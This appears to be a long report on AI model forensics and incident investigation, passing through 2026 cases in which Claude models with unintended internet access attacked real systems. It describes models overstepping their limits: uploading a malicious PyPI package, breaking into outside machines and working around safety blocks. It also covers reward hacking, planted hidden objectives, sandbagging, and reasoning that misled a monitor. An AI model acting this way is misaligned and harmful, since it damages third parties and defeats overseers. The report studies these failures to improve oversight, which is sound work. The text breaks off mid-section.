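An activation is a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest way to read one is with a probe, a small classifier. The examiner collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then fits a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the activation resembles those from texts with the property. The examiner must decide in advance what to look for, and the probe may detect something that merely accompanies it. A probe for "this website is simulated"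 might only pick up the formatting that simulated websites share.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary, without the examiner having to choose a property in advance. People or models then label each component by looking at the texts where it is strongest. The autoencoder can only find concepts in its dictionary.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training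 adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it to the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

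The formula does not reward descriptions for being true, and many contain invented details. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because they had no independent record of what the model believed or intended.

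The training method may also encourage descriptions that sound like thoughts. The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude, which they had asked to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

NLAs are most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can test. In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate concealment. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and they mentioned deception only when it wrote the answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much internal components contributed to an output. The graph showed the model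 relying more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's, which makes planned deception less likely.

Claims about beliefs are harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They found more signs in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and fewer when they made the tests more realistic. They could also increase or decrease these signs by adding a suitable pattern to the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that none of these checks shows that the activation is a belief about being tested. An activation that only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same results.

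This objection matters a great deal for incidents because people often dispute what the model "knew". Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answers it. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the description captured something that influenced the choice, though whether to call it a belief is still an open question.

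In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs can help determine if a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which is closer to the kind of question an examiner would ask. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They removed the false mark and asked again to see whether it had changed the answer. A separate model then tried to determine from the NLA's description whether the mark had changed the answer.

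Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA in several ways, including by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but no better at showing whether the hint had mattered, and longer training didn't help with this either. One possible reason is that a model's activations contain little information about what it would have done in a different situation. If so, the examiner would still need to rerun the model even with a perfect description of its activations.

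NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so examiners have to choose which passages to read. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text. This helped them detect fabricated material that ran through a long passage, but it diluted signals that appeared at only one point.

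### What the activations showed in Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic applied these methods to two of its four incidents, the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and the one involving an internal research model. It reports no activation results for the Opus 4.7 incident. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 made its task impossible, repeatedly tried to abandon it, and then broke into an outside system. Anthropic found this incident later and has so far studied it less closely.

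The examiners wanted to know whether Mythos 5's activations contained doubts that its writing left out. They mainly used NLAs, along with a simpler tool called the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

| What the examiners looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
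| T-lens signs of uncertainty where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA descriptions indicating a real environment where Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA signs of rationalisation when Mythos 5 told questioners its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
| The same signs when the internal model said it would not attack real targets but carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

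Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive on its own, but weakly suggestive that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Even that may slightly overstate what the 19% figure shows. At one of these points, the NLA described a real Stripe payment page. The page was in fact real, so the description could reflect what the model was looking at rather than a concealed belief. Running the NLA on similar exercises that were truly simulated would be a useful comparison. If it still described the environment as real in 19% of actions, the original finding would be very little evidence of concealment.

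The signs of rationalisation also have an innocent explanation, which Anthropic itself raises. When a model writes an argument that its surroundings are simulated and then continues, the phrase "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text it wrote.

The comparison for the internal research model looks more convincing, but the comparison group may be very small. The model said in 225 answers that it would not attack real targets, and carried on in 210 of them. If the comparison group was the other 15, about half of such groups would show no false signals even if the false-signal rate were 5%. The examiners found no sign in this model's original reasoning that it was withholding doubts, except for a consistent signal at one point, where it had established that its internet access was real and kept constructing reasons to go on.

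Anthropic says it trusts these tools less than the chain of thought and follow-up answers, because researchers have less experience interpreting the tools' results. The case that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way therefore rests mainly on the behavioural experiments. The activation results also support it, but they would not be enough to establish that the model knew its targets were real.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

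The most direct way to learn whether some training data caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that data. For a large model this is usually too expensive to do more than a few times, so researchers try to estimate the result instead.

An influence function makes this estimate for one training example at a time:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the model's trained weights, and z is the training example under suspicion.
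- f(θ) is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of the harmful output. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), shows how f would respond to a small change in each weight. The superscript T turns this list on its side so that it can be multiplied by the rest.
- L(z, θ) is the model's error on the example. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), shows how that error would respond to the same changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training error. It describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in the weights. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

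The formula comes from imagining that the example counts slightly more in training. The model's weights would then shift in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and multiplying this by ∇f(θ) gives the effect on the behaviour. A positive result means that counting the example more would make the harmful output more likely.

Suppose a model has only one weight, with ∇f = 3 and H = 2, and one training example has ∇L = −0.4. The example's influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one would lower f by about 0.6/1,000 = 0.0006. Individual examples often have effects this small, so an examiner usually looks for a group of related examples with high scores.

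The formula assumes that training ended at the weights with the lowest average error and that removing the example would change those weights only slightly. Large neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions well. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates much of its own training data. Removing one episode could change later episodes, and the formula doesn't account for this.

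Searching the training data is cruder but can work well. Schneider and Breitinger recommend looking for data related to the incident, and for data that would be out of place in a well-behaved system. The examiner still needs an idea of what to search for, and reading activations can help provide one. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the language well before the model switched, as if it had inferred that the user was really a foreign speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

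The faulty training data is a plausible cause of the switching. To confirm this, the researchers would need to remove or correct the faulty examples, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped.

### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5 but could not identify a single root cause. It first tested models from Claude 4 onwards in 12 simulated scenarios, running each scenario five times. A model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

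Several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5. Yet Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in only 21% of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. So a general tendency towards biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, can't fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly.

The examiners also searched the reinforcement learning records. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. But in Mythos 5, mild forms fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. Most of these episodes had little to do with simulations. In the most common kind, which made up 42% of flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for a violation.

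A narrower search found behaviour closer to the PyPI incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, some of which were unsolvable because of design errors. In one example, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The settings in these episodes really were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that such training may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

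The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't fully fit it. Within the relevant tasks, the rate of the behaviour fell from 0.65% to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in its training (0.21%) but behaved much better in the later simulations. The episodes could still be the cause despite their low rate, since a few strongly rewarded ones could have a large effect. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a model without them.

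Anthropic has a more direct comparison for another possible cause, because it trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early alignment environments, which are tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it only if it accepted that a task was impossible. The other left these out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

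To test this, the examiners compared two branches of training that started from the same checkpoint. The average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 at the split. It fell to 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and to 2.8 in a branch with more alignment environments. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across different models, because the branches share most of their history. It would be stronger if Anthropic had trained several branches of each kind, since training runs vary by chance, and had confirmed that nothing else differed, such as the penalty for asking questions. The result is also about what would have reduced the behaviour and doesn't explain where it came from.

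Another training experiment examined reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and tested eight of its production models. None carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit scoring flaws carried it out in 38% of runs. This shows that such training can produce this kind of attack. It can't establish that reward hacking caused the real incidents, but it gives investigators good reason to look for flawed training tasks.

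### What access to the model's internals adds

Researchers have tried to measure the value of internal access by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

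Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. Only one team had restricted access, so the difference could partly reflect the team itself, though the result is often taken as evidence for the value of white-box access. The successful teams also received the weights and data together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

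Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two in 2026 by giving AI agents different combinations of tools to investigate a model trained in the same way. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The training data alone was also very useful if the agents searched the right part of it. Agents limited to the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they spent most of their time searching the later stages.

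The NLA's success depended partly on knowledge that an incident examiner wouldn't have. The researchers read a particular layer of the model because earlier work had located the relevant concept there. When they trained NLAs on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the overall objective. An examiner investigating a new incident would have to try several layers and would see more false leads.

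*AuditBench* tested whether such results hold more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained each into a language model in four ways, making 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. These tools used another model to generate many varied prompts and combined them with techniques such as prefilling. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

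Part of the problem was that the agent used the tools badly. In one case, a sparse autoencoder identified text about competitive programming, which was closely related to the model's habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Better investigators might therefore gain more from internal access. The most successful "black-box" tools also need more access than the name suggests. Many commercial services don't let customers write the start of an answer or bypass the chat format, so an outside regulator might need special permission to use these tools.

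Black-box methods can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

All of these experiments involve planted behaviours, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that arose on their own. In one case, the Gemma-3-27B model misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, showing that the names had caused it.

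The researchers collected many such experiments and asked a separate AI agent to predict from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main target models or with any of the three families of predicting agent. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

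This result is probably a better guide to most incidents, because nobody plants the behaviour in advance. It covers only prompt edits, so activations could still reveal a hidden objective or a fact that the model never mentions. But an examiner who can run the model should usually test a suspected cause by editing the prompt, which cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2 per investigation. Reading activations makes more sense when the examiner has run out of hypotheses or suspects that the model recognises the tests. Internal access is also useful for more than reading activations, because only someone with the training data and checkpoints can look for the malformed examples behind the language switching or compare two branches of training.

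### What a second laboratory would need

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe these techniques as indicators rather than automatic proof, which fits the evidence well. A probe score or an NLA description shows that an activation is associated with some concept. If changing the activation also changes the behaviour, the examiner has evidence that the activation helps cause it. The strongest evidence about where the behaviour came from is that it changes when a developer changes the training. Even then, the result concerns a tendency, and the examiner still has to show that this tendency was at work in the particular incident.

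Other researchers need to be able to repeat each of these steps, but small technical details can make this difficult. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model's original behaviour depended on sampling settings and tiny differences in computation. They could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can reread the chain of thought and check how the company classified it. They can't check the activation results without access to the model. A full replication would require:

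- the exact weights, with their hash, and a secure machine on which to run them with the original settings
- the saved transcripts and the positions at which the examiners read activations
- the trained NLA or probe, the layer it reads, and the rules for counting a signal (Anthropic required signs of rationalisation in at least three of five repeated descriptions)
- the grading prompts, a sample of results that people had checked, and every test that found nothing
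- control transcripts, including some from environments that really were simulated
- for claims about training, the relevant checkpoints and data, a list of everything that differed between branches, and repeated training runs.

A developer could provide most of this confidentially, without publishing the weights. Repeating the training runs would be the most expensive part, and a second laboratory might have to use a smaller model. Researchers can already practise on open models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and several NLAs, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released all 56 of their test models.

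## How each task depends on and corrects the other

Anthropic published two accounts of the same incidents in 2026. For the first, published on 30 July, it relied on transcripts. For the second, published on 9 September, it also reran the models and studied their activations. The accounts agree about most of the events but not about why the models acted as they did. The second also includes an incident that Anthropic had missed in July and found while collecting more records.

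### What Anthropic concluded in July

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests and halted all such tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents. On 27 July it began contacting the affected organisations and notified Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

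Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that the models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. It based this on their chain of thought, where they often described their surroundings as simulated.

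The July account included some criticism of the models. Anthropic wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed. It also quoted the model's early reasoning that uploading the package to the real registry would be "NOT okay".

There was good evidence for an operational cause. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular also found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, much as Claude Opus 4.7 had done. Since two developers' models made the same mistake in one partner's tests, the tests were an obvious possible cause. In September Anthropic still thought that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had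 been isolated as intended.

### What changed by September

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Believed that the package registry was part of the simulation | Interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew that its target was real and carried on, in two of four runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise | Assumed that it had permission and almost never checked |
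| Internal research model | Stopped once it recognised a real target | May have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on in reruns |
| Case of most concern | Opus 4.7, for the data it reached | Mythos 5, for its misalignment |
| Overall cause | Mainly operational | An operational failure that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Incidents found | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |

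Anthropic conceded in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The case of most concern changed between July and September, which reflects a difference between the two tasks. In July Anthropic ranked the incidents by impact, and Opus 4.7 had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it ranked them by how worrying the model's conduct was. The first ranking helps decide which victims need help most urgently, and the second helps decide which model most needs retraining.

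The July description of how the internal research model stopped gave the sequence of events accurately. But Anthropic also cited the stop as one reason for "cautious optimism", and noted that only the newest of the three models had behaved this way. It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests.

Newer models did not consistently behave better in the later tests. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the older Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest of the four, did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.7.

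Some of the correction could have come without model forensics, from reading the July transcripts more sceptically. Mythos 5 had tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be an odd thing to need in a closed exercise. When outside computers installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account from 31 August, already named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the likely faults, while the company was still using reruns and interpretability methods to test that explanation.

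The model tests showed things that a transcript could not, including that Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence as real and that the internal model's stop was unusual.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July figure of 141,006 runs omits some that Anthropic should have examined but didn't. To save time, the company had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's review. They included a fourth incident, which involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

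Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

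Finding all four again is reassuring but weak evidence that the search would find every incident. By the Wilson formula, four successes out of four are consistent with a detection rate as low as about 51%. The four cases were also not a random sample of possible incidents, because the searchers already knew what they looked like.

Model forensics suggests that Mythos 5's written reasoning could mislead a reviewer searching old transcripts, as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Investigators could guard against this by running part of the search on the actions and tool results alone.

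The fourth incident also changed how the other three were understood. In July Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, but this one took place in January. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It ran a command to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times before it broke into an outside company's machine and read one person's private information.

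In its chain of thought, the model never described the environment as simulated. It usually treated the outside machines as part of the exercise and never asked whether it had permission to attack them. Opus 4.7 had also attacked without claiming that its target was simulated. So a false belief that the environment was simulated can't have caused all four incidents. Failure to consider who might be harmed fits them better, although Anthropic has examined the fourth only briefly. The search of the records corrected an explanation that could have seemed general if examiners had studied only Mythos 5 and the internal model.

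### What model forensics needs from incident investigation

A test on a model is only as good as the examiner's account of the original situation. The examiner needs:

- **The exact prompt.** Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access. An examiner whose copy lacked that line would judge a belief in a simulation too harshly.
- **The full context.** To keep it realistic, Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the model's history with the same process as the original test.
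- **The tool results, and what was really behind them.** Nobody can call a model's reading of the evidence biased without knowing the truth. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer in the UK incident was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human developer might equally well have written.
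- **The configuration.** The internal model lost its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. Without that fact, an examiner might think the model had abandoned a working target to look for an easier one.
- **The model version.** The four incidents involved four models, one of them an unfinished checkpoint, and results from one may not apply to another.
- **The order of events.** Examiners use it to decide where to restart.

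Two studies of the UK incident, both from 23 October, show how much a rerun's result can depend on where it starts. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examiners edited Mythos 5's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when the warning came before the attack began, the chance that the model would start it fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when the examiners added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

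Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model when it was about to submit its malicious code, and their clarifications didn't stop it at all. The edits also differed, so timing may not explain the whole gap in results. But an examiner with only a rough timeline could conclude either that warnings work or that they don't, depending on which restart point they picked.

### What incident investigation needs from model tests

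Investigators need model tests for four things:

- **To choose between explanations that fit the same records.** Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real companies, but only reruns could show that Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, while Mythos 5 mostly ignored signs that its targets were real.
- **To judge whether an event was typical.** The internal model's stop is the clearest example.
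- **To learn what else to search for.** Once Anthropic suspected biased reasoning, it looked through training records for episodes in which models excused bad behaviour by calling the setting simulated.
- **To judge whether a repair addresses the cause.**

Anthropic's proposed repairs show why the last of these needs both tasks. In July the company thought Claude probably wouldn't have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. By 31 August it was asking outside testers to put the scope in every prompt. It also wanted them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which might be false.

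This advice was sensible, but the September tests showed that reminders of the scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. Anthropic had also asked for monitoring that could end a run in real time, which doesn't depend on what the model retains.

Another July claim was that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the behaviour. In September the company checked this against the transcripts of the first three incidents and found that its filters for dangerous hacking would have stopped all three. A second safeguard, which checks each action in the coding product Claude Code before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

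Recorded actions can't show what a model would do after a block, so the examiners also did a limited number of reruns. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, but with simple changes that the safeguard caught again. The two models had similar block rates in the records but responded quite differently to the same safeguard.

The fourth incident is a warning in the other direction. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint already had a command for abandoning a broken task, but it didn't work. Reruns of the internal model had made adding such a command look like a simple repair. Developers would need to test both whether the command works in the harness and whether the model is willing to use it.

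### Whether the tasks can be separated

UK AISI largely separated the two tasks. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August 2026, a week after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI (2026) later described the report as a first step, which it followed with the separate study by Järviniemi and colleagues.

For the first report, investigators reviewed 122 runs and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. They could also test one possible cause from the records alone. In some runs, the prompt had wrongly suggested that no solution existed within the limits of the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct prompt, so the error couldn't be the whole explanation. AISI wrote that the evidence was mixed on whether the agent knew it was affecting real people, and that the analysis was continuing.

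AISI still made some claims about the agent's mind. It wrote that the faulty prompt had led the agent to *believe* there was no legitimate solution, although a prompt shows only what someone told the agent. It also described the agent as trying to deceive people. One could argue from this that the tasks are inseparable, because nobody can describe what an agent did without saying something about what it was trying to do.

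Investigators can describe a model's purpose in the timeline wherever the competing explanations agree on it. For example, everyone accepts that Mythos 5 was trying to get its package installed, so the timeline can include that. The explanations differ on whether the model knew that the victims were real, so investigators should record what it wrote and leave that question open. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, which is another reason to keep claims about its beliefs out of the timeline.

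Some steps divide more cleanly than others:

| Step | How far the tasks can divide it |
|---|---|
| Stopping runs, saving evidence, notifying victims | Incident investigation can do this alone, because it doesn't depend on motive |
| Listing actions and harm in order, checking the prompt and configuration | Incident investigation can do this alone |
| Measuring how often a model acts in a fixed situation, reading activations, comparing checkpoints | Model forensics can do this alone once it has the necessary material |
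| Searching for similar incidents | Incident investigation can start, but test results may change what to look for |
| Listing the possible explanations, choosing restart points and edits | Both tasks, with repeated exchange |
| Deciding whether the model read the evidence reasonably | Both, because examiners need to know what was real |
| Judging a repair | Both, because a repair can fail in the model or in the system around it |

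Investigators and forensic analysts have to exchange findings more than once because a test can change which parts of the records matter. Anthropic's examiners found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. None of these came while it was considering a harmful action, so someone compiling a timeline of the attack would have had little reason to mark them. They became relevant when the question was whether real surroundings made a difference to the model. The five passages are consistent with the reruns, in which stronger signs of a real system changed what the model wrote but not what it did.

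### What early publication cost

Anthropic attributed two of its July problems, the incomplete search and the claims about what Claude believed, to its wish to disclose quickly, but the two need different remedies.

The search was incomplete partly because Anthropic worked quickly, and a wider search takes longer. Anthropic could still have explained in July how it had selected the transcripts and warned that it might have missed some. The claims about belief were easier to avoid, because writing "the model described the registry as simulated" takes no longer than writing that the model believed it was. Anthropic published seven days after starting its review. AISI published seven days after detecting its incident and left the question of belief open.

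Publishing early also had benefits. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to search their own records while the subject was urgent, and outsiders could begin to examine its explanation. Most of the repairs it announced on 31 August, such as checking that a test environment is sealed and that its task is solvable, make sense whether the models were confused or reckless, so a developer can make them before settling the motive.

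But the first explanation spreads quickly. On 31 July, The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments* reported that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and that only the internal research model had stopped itself. Anthropic issued its retraction almost six weeks later. An early report could reduce this problem by listing which conclusions still depend on model tests and when the results are due.

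More time doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Anthropic corrected two errors in its September assessment a day later. It had written that the malicious package stayed online for about 90 minutes, but the package was up for less than an hour. It had also written that the internal model penetrated several neighbouring systems, but the model got into only one. The July account had listed the package as online for roughly an hour and described one compromised company, so a check against that earlier timeline would have flagged both errors.

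## What model examiners should be told, and when

Anthropic's examiners could judge whether Claude Mythos 5 had interpreted its surroundings sensibly only because they knew which systems were real. Examiners may run the wrong test if they lack the facts of an incident, but if they are also told what the investigators think happened, they may start to find what that theory predicts. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias, which occurs when case information irrelevant to a test influences how the examiner interprets it.

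As early as 1894, a treatise on disputed handwriting advised that examiners should preferably not know which result their client wanted. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes two ways of running a crime laboratory. In the CSI model, scientists work alongside detectives, help steer the case and then interpret the tests. They know what to test, but they are exposed to bias. In the blind service model, scientists receive coded samples and a list of tests to run, which protects them from bias but means they may answer the wrong question.

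Thompson knows of no laboratory that fits either model exactly, but he found that blind testing was rare. One DNA analyst in California wrote in the case notes that the suspect was a gang member who kept escaping punishment, and that the prosecutor wanted to connect him to the scene. Neither fact was relevant to reading the DNA profile. A developer is close to the CSI model if its incident team writes the timeline and then reruns the AI model.

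### Fingerprints and DNA

In 2006 Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave six fingerprint experts eight comparisons each. The experts had judged all of these prints before but didn't know it. The Scotsman reports that the researchers supplied false information for four of the eight, suggesting that a print came from the criminal or that police had ruled it out when the opposite was true. Four of the six experts changed at least one decision, and one changed three.

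The experts changed their decisions in six of the 48 comparisons (12.5%). They were most likely to do so when the prints were difficult or when they had received extra information about the case. Experts may also contradict themselves without any prompting, so context may not explain all six changes.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) used a much stronger suggestion in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They gave five experts prints that they had previously judged to match, but presented them as the prints from the Mayfield case, a notorious FBI error. According to *The Psychologist*, only one expert still called them a match. Three said they didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

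The experts worked in their usual laboratories, and the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, describes the study as the first under real working conditions. But the study was tiny, and by the Wilson formula, four changes out of five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 96%. The false story also strongly implied that the correct answer was "no match", which is a stronger hint than most examiners would get about a case.

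DNA analysis has a reputation for being more objective. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested this with evidence from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law required other evidence to corroborate his testimony, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one suspect as a contributor to a sample containing several people's DNA.

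Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background of the case, to 17 examiners at one accredited laboratory. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the story influenced the original analysts. The researchers didn't randomly assign examiners to hear the story or not, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. The researchers also chose the case, so it may not be typical. Their evidence that the work involves subjective judgement is stronger, because 17 colleagues with the same data and guidelines gave three different answers. Dror and Hampikian stress that this applies to complex mixtures. A clear sample from one person leaves much less room for judgement, and so for bias.

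Tests on AI models leave a lot of room for judgement. An examiner chooses where to restart a transcript, what to edit, what counts as harm and when to stop testing. In the UK incident, warnings had little effect on Mythos 5 once the attack was under way, so an examiner who expected the model to be reckless could, in good faith, choose a late restart point and see the recklessness they expected.

### The Mayfield error

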